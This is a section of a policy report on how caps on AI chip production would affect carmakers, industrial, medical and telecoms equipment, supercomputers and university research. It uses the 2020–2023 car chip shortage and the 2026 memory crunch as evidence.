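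## What does the car chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 teach?

Between 2020 and 2023, carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned because they couldn't get enough chips. Most of the missing chips were cheap ones made on mature nodes. The shortage is the best-documented case of an industry losing chip factory capacity to other customers. It happened without a cap on production, but some kinds of cap could have the same effect on carmakers.

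### How the shortage developed

When the pandemic closed car plants in the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cut their chip orders. Foundries gave the freed capacity to makers of laptops, consoles and other electronics, which people at home were buying in large numbers. Car sales recovered within months, but by then production lines were full. Chip manufacturers were reluctant to go back to car chips because chips for electronics were more profitable, according to the Richmond Fed's *Supply Chain Disruptions, Inflation, and the Fed*.

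Factory shutdowns then reduced supply further. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power in Texas, and Samsung, NXP and Infineon had to stop their factories in Austin. On 19 March a fire damaged a Renesas factory in Naka, Japan, that made microcontrollers, the single-chip computers that control a car's brakes, windows and engine. Renesas restarted the line after about a month but did not return to full capacity until late June. Covid outbreaks also closed factories elsewhere in Asia.

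Carmakers ran short of chips even though the world was not making fewer of them. *Bottlenecks, Shortages, and Soaring Prices in the U.S. Economy* (Datta, Feiveson and colleagues, 2022), a note by Federal Reserve economists, found that chip shipments were well above their pre-pandemic trend during the shortage, and that carmakers were short partly because other industries were taking the chips. Cars also needed more chips than before. An electric car had about 2,000, roughly twice as many as a petrol car.

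Late in 2021 the US government asked companies about the shortage and received more than 150 replies. The Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reported that demand for the chips buyers had most trouble getting was as much as 17 per cent higher than in 2019. The typical buyer's stock of these chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. A two- or three-week factory closure in Asia could therefore stop an American car plant. Chip factories had been running at more than 90 per cent of capacity since mid-2020, so they could do little to increase output.

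Buyers made the shortage worse by ordering more than they needed. Suppose a manufacturer can make 100 chips, its customers need and order 117, and it fills the same proportion of every order. Each customer gets 85 per cent of what it ordered. If they all respond by ordering 17 per cent more, orders rise to 137 and each customer gets only 73 per cent. The apparent shortage has grown from 17 chips to 37, although customers need no more chips than before.

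Some of the extra orders were sensible, because buyers needed to rebuild their stocks. Raising a stock from five days' supply to 40 takes 35 days' worth of chips, nearly a tenth of a year's use. Chip manufacturers couldn't easily tell these orders from duplicates, because carmakers buy most of their chips through parts suppliers such as Bosch. The Commerce survey found that producers often lacked a clear view of demand, but it did not measure how much of that demand was double ordering.

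### Why cheap chips stopped whole cars

The worst shortages were of microcontrollers, analogue chips that manage power, and chips for sensors and switches. Many of the scarce microcontrollers used process nodes between 40 and 250 nanometres, which were often more than 15 years old. Such a chip might cost a few dollars, but a car can't leave the factory without the one that controls its brakes. Replacing it with another model usually means rewriting software and repeating safety tests.

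Chips made up 1.3 per cent of the value of the US car industry's purchases, according to a 2021 analysis on FXStreet. By that measure, each dollar of missing chips could delay the use of about $76 of other materials and parts. Cars also use many different chips, which makes it more likely that at least one will be missing. If a model needs 300 types and each is in stock 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the factory has all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time.

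Carmakers left out features such as heated seats and saved their chips for the most profitable models. They also built cars with parts missing and stored them until the chips arrived. General Motors had about 95,000 unfinished vehicles in mid-2022.

A carmaker could have paid ten times the normal price for a $5 chip and still made money on the car. But higher offers had limited effect, partly because chip manufacturers had already promised their capacity to other customers. Datta and colleagues note that some producers keep prices below the level that would balance supply and demand, to avoid accusations of profiteering or to protect long relationships with customers. Some buyers then go without, however much they would pay. TSMC has also been cautious about raising prices in 2026, so under a cap on leading-edge wafers, carmakers might not be able to secure chips by offering more than phone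 makers.

### Why new factories came too late

According to the survey, the main bottleneck was a lack of wafer capacity. Chip companies invested close to $150 billion in 2021, up from a previous record of $115 billion, but much of the money went into newer technology. Mature chips are cheap because the machines that make them were paid off long ago. A company that built a new factory would have to sell at the same prices while still paying for its equipment. Even before the pandemic, chipmakers had trouble finding machines for older nodes.

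Manufacturers were also afraid of opening new plants just as demand fell, according to Geopolitical Futures' *Chip Manufacturing and Cars*. Demand for electronics did fall in 2022. TSMC, among the companies that built anyway, announced a factory in Kumamoto, Japan, in November 2021, in which the car-parts maker Denso later invested. The factory began production at the end of 2024, after the shortage had ended.

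### What the shortage cost

Carmakers produced nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected, and some analysts put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion, according to the Department of Commerce. That is about $26,000 for each missing vehicle. Carmakers charged more for the cars they did build, so lost revenue overstates the harm to them, and much of the cost fell on people who needed a car. General Motors expected the shortage to cost it $1 billion to $2 billion in 2021 but ended the year with a record operating profit.

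New cars cost 11.8 per cent more in the United States in December 2021 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Used-car prices rose faster, since buyers who couldn't find a new car turned to used ones. Used-car prices rose by almost 30 per cent in the year to May 2021 and accounted for about a third of that month's rise in consumer prices, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. The Richmond Fed put the total increase in used-car prices at 50 per cent. Used cars made up about 4 per cent of the consumer price index basket, so that increase raised the index by about 2 per cent (0.04 × 50).

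The chip shortage did not cause all of those 2 points, because government payments to households and low interest rates also gave people more money to spend on cars. But the 2 points exclude new cars, and the Cleveland researchers found evidence that a lack of chips was holding down US car production.

Forecasters expected the shortage to end sooner than it did. In July 2021, the Cleveland Fed's *Semiconductor Shortages and Vehicle Production and Prices* gave a best guess of six to nine months for the effects on new-car prices to fade. Eleven months later, Datta and colleagues found that US production was still well below its pre-pandemic level and that dealers' lots were empty. The world built about 92 million vehicles in 2019, 80 million in 2021 and 85 million in 2022, according to the manufacturers' association OICA. Output didn't pass its 2019 level until 2023. IDC made a similar mistake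 about memory at the end of 2025, so early estimates of how long a cap would disrupt other industries may also be too short.

### What governments did

The US government set up an early-warning system for factory closures caused by Covid and brought chip manufacturers and their customers together. Ford formed a partnership with the foundry GlobalFoundries, and General Motors made agreements with seven chip companies. These measures gave manufacturers and customers better information but couldn't increase the supply of wafers. The Department of Commerce said that private companies were in the best position to deal with the immediate shortage.

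In July 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which included about $52 billion for the chip industry, $2 billion of it reserved for mature chips. The European Union's Chips Act came into force in September 2023. Both laws may make a future shortage less likely, but factories take years to build, so neither did much to end this one. The fall in demand for electronics probably helped more, by freeing capacity for car chips. This is encouraging for a product cap, which would also remove a competing buyer, but carmakers still had to wait many months to benefit.

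### Which car chips would a cap affect?

A cap on leading-edge wafers, HBM or advanced packaging would not directly affect most of the chips that carmakers lacked in 2021. The table lists those chips separately from the parts of a car that a cap could affect.

| Part | How manufacturers make it | Direct effect of a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontrollers | Mostly mature nodes, with memory built in | Almost none |
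| Power, analogue and sensor chips | Mature nodes, often on 200-millimetre wafers | Almost none |
| Driver-assistance and screen processors | Leading-edge or close to it in newer cars | Scarcer under a wafer cap; usually more plentiful under a product cap |
| DRAM | Same factories as HBM | Scarcer under a cap on all DRAM wafers; more plentiful under a product cap |

The 2021 shortage is still relevant because a car missing one of its 1,000 chips is equally hard to sell whether that chip costs $2 or $200. Carmakers could sell more cars without advanced driver assistance, but they would struggle to leave out the screen processor, which in many new models also runs the speedometer and the reversing camera. A wafer cap could therefore delay car production even if every microcontroller arrived on time. However, carmakers need far fewer of these processors than phone makers do, and a rise in chip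 prices would be a much smaller share of the price of a car than of a phone. If TSMC kept supplying carmakers, a wafer cap would probably make cars somewhat more expensive rather than stop production.

Driver-assistance processors could also fall under a product cap, depending on the definition of an AI chip. They spend much of their time on matrix arithmetic, and Nvidia's Drive Thor for cars uses the same Blackwell design as its data-centre chips. Drive Thor has no HBM, though, so a definition that required HBM would exclude it.

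A definition based on nodes would affect other car chips. The MIRI draft treaty's category of "advanced computer chips" covers those made at 28 nanometres or smaller. The Martens Centre's *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (2026) notes that people usually define mature chips as those made at 28 nanometres and above, so a 28-nanometre chip counts as both advanced and mature. Most of the microcontrollers that ran short in 2021 used older nodes and would fall outside the treaty's category. Some newer microcontrollers from Renesas and Infineon use 28 nanometres and would come under the treaty's export rules, though not its cap.

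### Carmakers and the memory shortage of 2026

AI has already made the DRAM used in cars scarce. Samsung, Micron and SK hynix supply about 90 per cent of the memory in cars, according to a November 2026 article on carmakers by 张. The average car's memory has also grown, from 90 gigabytes of DRAM and flash combined in 2023 to 278 gigabytes in 2026, according to Micron. TrendForce reports that memory makers have promised so much of their 2027 output to AI customers that other buyers will get only 60 to 70 per cent of what they asked for, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026).

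Bosch estimates that in 2027 a car's memory, circuit boards and capacitors will cost 2,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $300 to $450) more for a petrol car with basic driver assistance, and 20,000 to 25,000 yuan more for a car with the best driver-assistance and screen systems. Bosch sells such systems, so it has an interest in preparing customers for higher prices, but carmakers' figures are of a similar size. The Chinese electric-car maker Nio said each car cost about 14,000 yuan more to build in the second quarter of 2026 than at the end of 2025, and attributed about 10,000 yuan of that to memory.

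Chinese carmakers can't easily absorb these costs. Their profit margin on building vehicles was 1.5 per cent in the first half of 2026. On an electric or hybrid car sold at October's average price of 154,000 yuan, that margin would be about 2,300 yuan, roughly the extra cost Bosch expects for the simplest cars. Raising prices is also difficult, because car sales in China were 27 per cent lower in October than a year earlier. BYD has nevertheless raised the price of its driver-assistance option by 20 per cent, according to *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* (Morales, 2026).

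Unlike in 2021, when carmakers had plenty of buyers and too few chips, carmakers in China in 2026 have too few buyers, and scarce memory mostly reduces their profits. *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* (Huang, 2026) reports sharper shortages in China than elsewhere because cars with advanced electronics are spreading quickly there. American carmakers are under less strain. General Motors expected higher costs for materials, transport and chips to total about $2 billion in 2026, according to KSL's *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*, but its core profit in the third quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier.

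A product cap could free far more memory than carmakers need. Each Nvidia Rubin uses about as much DRAM production capacity as 1,600 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so if a car has 16 gigabytes of DRAM, making one fewer Rubin would free enough capacity for 100 cars. Making a million fewer would free enough for more cars than the world builds in a year. But phone and PC makers would want the same capacity, and many cars use DDR4 or its low-power version, which the big manufacturers are phasing out. Those manufacturers would have to keep old production lines open, or carmakers would have to redesign and retest their electronics for newer memory.

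Carmakers have started to depend less on scarce memory. Some are buying from Chinese suppliers such as ChangXin. BYD, Horizon Robotics and others have developed chips or designs that they expect to save 2,000 to 3,000 yuan of memory per car. Such changes would also reduce the effect of a cap on DRAM wafers, although they take time to reach new models.

### Could a cap affect mature chips indirectly?

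Manufacturers could close or convert the older lines that car chips depend on. TSMC and Samsung have been cutting their 200-millimetre wafer capacity since 2025, and TrendForce expects world capacity to fall 2.4 per cent in 2026. 张 also reports that growing production of HBM and newer flash is squeezing the mature lines that make the small flash chips in cars, and that some large manufacturers have left that market. AI is only part of the explanation, because old lines also earn little and demand for most mature chips was weak in 2026.

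A product cap could slow these closures, because it would make converting an old line to AI work less profitable. A cap on leading-edge wafers could speed them up if chip designers moved some products to older nodes, where they would compete for capacity with the more advanced car chips. Few phone or PC chips could move as far back as 90 or 180 nanometres, so ordinary microcontrollers would be fairly safe.

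Retaliation between governments could do more damage, as carmakers found in 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors, and some cars contain hundreds of them. Hazarika (2025), an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, estimated that Nexperia had about 5 per cent of the market for such parts in cars by revenue, but a much larger share by number of parts. About 80 per cent of its capacity for finished products was in China, most of it at an assembly and testing plant in Dongguan.

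On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to take the power to block decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. It cited serious governance failings and said normal production could continue (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Four days later, China barred Nexperia's Chinese arm from exporting certain products without a licence. By the end of October, Honda had halved output at its Canadian factory and closed its Mexican one (Bloomberg News, *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage*, 2025). DIGITIMES reported that Bosch had put workers at three plants on reduced hours or temporary leave.

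Hazarika had expected substitution to be fairly easy because several other companies make equivalent parts. That was broadly right for Toyota, which reported little effect. But replacing these parts, which typically cost a few cents each, still involves paperwork and safety checks. WardsAuto reported that Honda's finance chief said the company would lose 110,000 vehicles in North America to the shortage. World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit* put the effect on Honda's profit at 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, which is roughly $9,000 per lost vehicle.

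Supplies began to recover after about two months. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November, citing China's steps to restore supply, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Honda's North American plants began returning to normal late that month.

The dispute over who controls Nexperia has continued. A Dutch court ordered an investigation into the company's governance in February 2026, and Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan in May. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia responded with its own lawsuit in November, and Wingtech rejects the claim. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that later in November, officials appointed by a Dutch court to oversee the company were preparing to look for investors. Nexperia's Chinese arm has meanwhile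 built a separate supply chain.

A worldwide cap would need China to cooperate with the United States and its allies. If the agreement broke down, or if one side tried to impose a cap on the other, mature chips would be an obvious target for retaliation. Carmakers could then lose parts that the cap never covered. Keeping several months' stock would be a cheap precaution, because the parts cost so little.

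### Industrial, medical and telecoms equipment

A cap would hardly affect most of the industrial controllers that run machines such as pumps and conveyor belts because, like a car's simpler electronics, they use microcontrollers with built-in memory. Factory computers that inspect products with cameras are more like PCs and need DRAM and faster processors. Manufacturers often sell the same industrial equipment for ten years or more, so the end of DDR4 production is a bigger problem for them than for laptop makers.

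Medical devices vary just as much in the chips they need. An infusion pump needs mostly mature chips, while a modern CT scanner may also need graphics processors and large amounts of memory to turn its measurements into images. Medical manufacturers were among the companies short of mature chips in 2021. In June 2026, American medical-device companies joined carmakers, retailers and electronics companies in warning the US government about the memory shortage, TechNews reported. Medical-device companies buy small quantities and may need a regulator's approval before changing a part, so they would have trouble adapting to a cap on DRAM wafers unless they got priority over other buyers.

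Telecoms equipment is the most exposed of the three. Home broadband routers need DRAM, and some processors in mobile base stations and large network switches come from leading-edge or nearly leading-edge lines. A cap on leading-edge wafers could therefore delay network upgrades, though existing equipment would keep working. Under a product cap, network operators would face less competition for processors and memory, and AI data centres would also need fewer network switches.

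## What would supercomputers and university research lose?

Most large supercomputers run on AI accelerators or closely related chips, so a product cap would restrict science directly. Phone makers and carmakers could gain from the wafers and memory freed by the cap, but a laboratory wanting 40,000 accelerators would need part of the quota. It would have to outbid AI companies for that share unless the rules reserved some for research.

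Science uses so few chips that reserving some for it would hardly loosen a cap. But a supercomputer built for physics can also train AI models, and laboratories are planning some of the newest ones for AI training.

### Why science runs on AI accelerators

A supercomputer usually simulates something that is hard to experiment on, such as the climate or a nuclear explosion. The program divides the system into millions of small cells and repeats nearly the same arithmetic for each cell at every time step. Graphics processors are good at this because they have thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. In 2012 Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built Titan, which its Leadership Computing Facility calls the first supercomputer to use graphics processors on a large scale. AI companies later adopted the same kind of chip, and their purchases now pay for most of its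 development.

Accelerators also save electricity. El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer, does 61 billion calculations a second for each watt it uses, according to *Highlights* (2026) from TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year. Japan's Fugaku, which has only ordinary processors, does about 15 billion. At Fugaku's efficiency, a machine as fast as El Capitan would need about 122 megawatts instead of 30. Part of the difference is due to age, since Fugaku dates from 2020.

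In June 2026, 276 of the 500 machines on the Top500 list had accelerators. They include most of the largest machines, so their share of the list's computing power is higher. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) put that share at 86 per cent of the list's theoretical speed in November 2025.

### How many chips do the largest machines use?

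Four of the five machines that have passed one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers) use accelerators. The table lists them with four newer American systems.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | Built or due | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 39,424 AMD MI250X | 2022 | Materials, energy, biology |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | 63,744 Intel Max | 2023 | Aircraft design, cosmology, climate, materials |
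| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 2024 | Nuclear weapons simulation |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 2025 | European research and AI |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, US | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 2026 | AI for science, some simulation |
| Equinox | Argonne, US | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned | Training AI models for science |
| Solstice | Argonne, US | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned | Training AI models for science |
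| Discovery | Oak Ridge, US | AMD MI430X, number not announced | 2028 | Simulation and AI |

The accelerator counts come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* for El Capitan, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora Machine Overview* for Aurora, and the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* for JUPITER. Frontier has grown since it opened. *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) lists it with 37,632 accelerators, while DOE Leadership Computing's *HPC Resources* now lists 9,856 nodes with four each, or 39,424.

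The first four machines contain about 171,000 accelerators. Many are older than an H100 or slower at AI work, so the total is roughly 137,000 H100-equivalents, measured by rated speed on 16-bit numbers. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites another Epoch estimate that more than 15 million are installed worldwide and that the amount added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 9 million of them, or three fifths, would have been added in the latest year.

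El Capitan therefore equals about 0.5 per cent of one year's production, and the four machines together 1.5 per cent, although laboratories bought them over several years. Elon Musk's AI company had 550,000 accelerators at a single site, Colossus 2, in September 2026, more than three times as many as the four machines combined.

Scaling up from JUPITER, which has a theoretical speed of 1.23 exaflops from 23,536 chips, gives a rough figure for all large supercomputers. The accelerated machines on the November 2025 list had a combined speed of 19.1 exaflops, which would take about 367,000 such chips, or 2.4 per cent of the 15 million. This figure includes some company machines, such as Microsoft's Eagle, and leaves out laboratories that don't report to the list.

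If laboratories replaced those 367,000 chips every five years, they would need about 73,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is less than 1 per cent of current production, 1.6 per cent of a quota that halved production, and 8 per cent of one that cut it by 90 per cent. An exemption for large supercomputers would therefore take up little of the quota unless the cap were extremely tight.

### Could a science machine train a large AI model?

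TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, a test that lets machines do most of the work in the low-precision numbers that AI uses. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops, or 1.67 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If El Capitan could train a model at its HPL-MxP speed, it would do that many operations in about 1.2 million seconds, or two weeks. Real training might be slower but would still take weeks.

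Whether diverting a supercomputer to AI training is dangerous depends on how much other AI computing power exists. Colossus 2 has about thirty times El Capitan's AI computing power, so El Capitan would need two and a half years to match one month of training there. Diverting a supercomputer would therefore gain an AI company very little today. But under an agreement as strict as the MIRI draft, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, El Capitan could reach the limit in about 17 hours.

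Inspectors would also have trouble monitoring El Capitan. Livermore keeps it in a secure facility. Its main purpose is to keep American nuclear weapons safe and reliable without underground tests, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). The United States is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors see what it runs. A treaty could cover it by counting its chips and measuring its power use from outside, but neither method would distinguish weapons simulation from AI training.

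Equinox and Solstice raise a different problem, because training AI is their stated purpose. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* reports that scientists will use them to train new frontier models for open science. They are part of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that uses AI to speed up research. With 100,000 Blackwell chips, Solstice would have the AI computing power of about 227,000 H100s, more than Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and JUPITER combined. A rule that exempted any machine in a national laboratory would also exempt Solstice.

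Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists Solstice and the smaller Equinox as still in planning, although the Department of Energy, in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, promised delivery of Equinox in 2026. Governments could therefore decide how a cap would apply to both machines before Argonne installed most of the chips.

### The conflict over FP64

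Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, known as FP64, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The 16-bit format common in AI keeps only three or four. If a climate model used that format to store a temperature of 288 kelvin and added 0.001 at each step, the temperature would never change, because the nearest numbers the format can represent are 0.25 away and each sum would round back to 288. Neural networks tolerate such errors because no single number in them matters much.

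The extra digits take up space on the chip, because the area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. An FP64 multiplier is about twenty times as large as a 16-bit one. A designer who sells mostly to AI companies has good reason to use that space for AI circuits instead. The table gives the manufacturers' ratings for matrix arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second.

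| Accelerator | Year | FP64 | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X (Frontier) | 2021 | 96 | 383 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 |
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 2023 | 123 | 980 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 40 | 2,250 |
| AMD MI355X (Lux) | 2025 | 78 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 1.3 | 2,250 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 4,000 |

Scientists buy chips designed around the needs of other customers. Between the H100 and Rubin, Nvidia quadrupled 16-bit speed and halved FP64 speed. The B300 has almost no FP64. AMD has kept more, but the MI355X has only about half the matrix FP64 of the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip in 2023.

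The loss of FP64 matters less than the table suggests for programs that spend most of their time waiting for data. TOP500 measures performance on this kind of work with a second test, HPCG, which does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. El Capitan runs HPCG at about 1 per cent of its speed on the main test, HPL, which does far more arithmetic per number.

AI chips can help programs whose speed depends on memory. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan has about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and Switzerland's Alps has 10,752 of the older GH200s. Alps is more than three times as fast on the HPL benchmark. On HPCG, which depends more on memory speed, CHIE-4 is slightly ahead, at 3.76 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) to Alps's 3.67. Nvidia gave the B200 faster memory for AI, and these programs benefit too.

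The B200 and B300 can each read about 8 terabytes a second, or about a trillion 64-bit numbers. A program that does two operations on each number needs 2 trillion FP64 operations a second to keep up. The B200 can do 40 trillion, but the B300 can do only 1.3 trillion, so its weak FP64 would slow the program down. Scientists can manage with much less FP64 performance than the H100 has, as long as chip designers don't remove nearly all of it.

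### Would a cap help or hurt?

A product cap with no exemption would hurt laboratories that need new accelerators, because their budgets are fixed, while AI companies can pay more for each chip if they expect to earn the money back. A cap on HBM or advanced packaging would have a similar effect, because scientific accelerators need both.

Science may already be losing hardware to AI. The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993 (TOP500, 2026). The organisers told reporters that new hardware was going into large AI clusters, and Shilov (2026) reached the same conclusion. The low number is weak evidence on its own, because several laboratories had recently finished their largest machines and cloud companies often don't submit results. But the fastest new machine, in South Korea, also suggests that science is losing out, because it uses GH200s,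 which are two generations behind Nvidia's latest chips.

Cheaper memory would offset part of the damage. By Martin's figures, Frontier has 4.6 pebibytes of ordinary DRAM in addition to its HBM. At market prices for DDR5, that much memory would have cost about $21 million in October 2025 and $116 million in September 2026, compared with about $600 million for the whole machine. A product cap that brought memory prices down could save a laboratory tens of millions of dollars, though the saving would be little use without accelerators.

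A cap alone would probably not bring FP64 back. Suppose a new accelerator costs $1 billion to design. That adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if a million are sold, but nearly $14,000 if only 73,000 are sold, the number that large supercomputers might buy in a year. Scientists get their chips at a tolerable price because AI companies share the design cost, and a cap would leave fewer AI sales to spread it over.

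The effect on laboratories could depend on the unit in which regulators set the quota. If they counted only low-precision arithmetic, double-precision (FP64) arithmetic would not count, so a designer who had used up the quota could still add FP64 and sell the chip to laboratories. Regulators might then also treat strong FP64 performance as one sign that a chip deserved an exemption.

### What could replace AI accelerators?

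The world's fastest supercomputer, China's LineShine in Shenzhen, has no accelerators. It reached 2.198 exaflops in June 2026, more than 20 per cent ahead of El Capitan. 翁 reports that US export controls prevented its builders from using American graphics processors, so they developed their own 304-core processor. LineShine's total core count implies that it has about 45,000 of these processors, about as many as El Capitan has accelerators.

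LineShine performs well even apart from its size. It achieved 80 per cent of its theoretical speed on HPL, compared with 64 per cent for El Capitan, and it leads on HPCG with 22 petaflops to El Capitan's 17. It does about 52 billion calculations a second per watt, about 15 per cent fewer than El Capitan but twice as many as Aurora. According to 翁, more than 220 scientific applications already run on it. Other laboratories would have to adapt programs written for graphics processors, which can take years.

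LineShine has no accelerators, but it could still train a model the size of GPT-4 in about a month. On the HPL-MxP benchmark it reached 7.92 exaflops, the same as JUPITER with its 23,536 Nvidia chips. That was 3.6 times its HPL speed, a modest gain from lower-precision arithmetic that TOP500 (2026) attributes to its use of ordinary processors alone. A cap that defined AI chips as accelerators would not count LineShine's processors, but a cap on leading-edge wafers could restrict them along with all other chips made on those wafers.

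Designers can also keep FP64 in an accelerator, as AMD did with the MI300A. The Italian energy company Eni built a machine with that chip in 2026 that does about 65 billion calculations a second per watt, more than any of the five exascale machines. AMD plans to keep FP64 in the MI430X too, which StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* describes as the MI400-series chip for scientific computing and government AI. Oak Ridge will use it in Discovery, due in 2028, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*.

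Exempting chips with strong FP64 performance from the cap would help scientific computing, but it would also exempt excellent AI chips such as the MI300A. The MI300A is about as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, and El Capitan, which uses MI300As, has the world's best result on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP.

Mixed-precision methods are one of two ways software can get FP64 accuracy from AI circuits. They find an approximate answer with lower-precision numbers, then correct it in several steps until it is as accurate as a 64-bit answer. The HPL-MxP benchmark works this way, and CHIE-4 ran it 24 times as fast as HPL. But the benchmark only solves a very large system of linear equations, so programs that do other work may gain much less.

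Emulation is more general. It represents each 64-bit number by several short ones, multiplies those on the AI circuits and combines the results. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura reported in 2025 that emulation multiplied large matrices 1.4 times as fast as a GH200's own FP64 circuits and did 43 per cent more work for the same energy. Nvidia advertises about 200 trillion emulated FP64 operations a second for Rubin, six times what the chip's FP64 circuits can do. But emulation speeds up matrix multiplication, which takes much of the time in some chemistry programs and very little in most weather or fluid simulations.

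Emulation would also make science more dependent on the circuits that a cap is meant to limit. A laboratory that now needs 40 trillion FP64 operations a second could buy a chip with strong FP64 and weak AI performance, if someone made one, but it would need an AI chip if it relied on emulation.

### What do university researchers have now?

Universities have far fewer chips than national laboratories. The University of Toulouse's KAIROS is the most energy-efficient machine on the June 2026 list but ranks 445th for speed. Judging by its core count, it has just 64 GH200s. The MIRI draft would require monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, a quarter of KAIROS's size, and this would affect many university clusters.

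Some universities host much larger machines for researchers across the country. The State of AI Report lists 5,448 GH200 chips in Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and 608 in DeltaAI at the University of Illinois. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 320 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

Research groups often have only a few chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight graphics processors for a few days at a time, and most had no money for cloud computing. Only about a tenth had access to H100s. The survey was small and covered only AI researchers, who presumably need accelerators more than most academics, so it is better evidence of a shortage in AI research than across universities in general.

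Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 graphics processors. In the same paper, Khandelwal and colleagues showed that with more efficient software they could train it in 18 days on four A100s, Nvidia's chip before the H100. A small group can use a model this size to study how language models learn, but it is about a thousandth the size of the largest commercial ones.

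Governments have tried to fill part of the gap. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Through it, researchers can apply for time on government supercomputers or for computing that companies have donated. The pilot had supported more than 600 projects by late 2025, but it began with far less funding than the $2.6 billion over six years that a federal task force had recommended. Britain has a similar AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI.

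The European Union is adding AI machines to its shared supercomputing centres. The State of AI Report lists plans for over 8,000 chips in Bologna, 1,920 in Barcelona and 860 in Stuttgart. Together the three sites would have about 2 per cent as many chips as Colossus 2.

### Would a cap price researchers out?

A product cap alone would probably reduce the amount of computing university researchers can afford, because rents for existing accelerators would rise along with prices for new ones. Epoch AI estimates that a one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and little more than $2 in 2024. At $2 an hour, a project that needs 2,000 hours on an H100 costs $4,000. A group with a $40,000 grant can afford ten such projects, or five if a cap doubles the rent.

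Researchers could turn to gaming cards, but many already have, and those cards are expensive too. Four RTX 5090s for a laboratory workstation would cost about $8,000 at list price and $34,000 at October 2026 prices. Like gamers, researchers would be more likely to benefit from a cap if they can use a cheaper card.

A cap would reduce the number of second-hand accelerators that reach universities. AI companies normally retire old chips because new ones do more work for the same electricity. If they couldn't buy enough new chips, they would keep the old ones longer. Most of the 15 million H100-equivalents already installed would stay in use by their present owners.

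A cap that came with limits on AI training could instead make more computing power available to researchers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had access to more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and spent most of its computing budget that year on research and training. If an agreement stopped most of that work, the freed capacity could exceed that of all the accelerated supercomputers on the TOP500 list combined. Some of it would go to serving paying customers, since demand for existing AI is strong. But the price of renting chips would probably fall, at least for a while, and researchers could benefit if the agreement allowed them to use the chips.

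A wafer cap would be worse for most academics because it would make ordinary processors scarcer as well as accelerators, so groups that never do AI work would also pay more. Many university programs in statistics, genetics or engineering run on ordinary servers and would not benefit from an exemption for accelerators.

### What could shared machines replace?

If a cap left universities with few new accelerators, they could get the most use from them by sharing. The Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 chips, only about 0.06 per cent of a year's world production, and they provide about 48 million chip-hours a year. If researchers used 80 per cent of that time and each project needed 2,000 hours, the machine could support about 19,000 projects a year.

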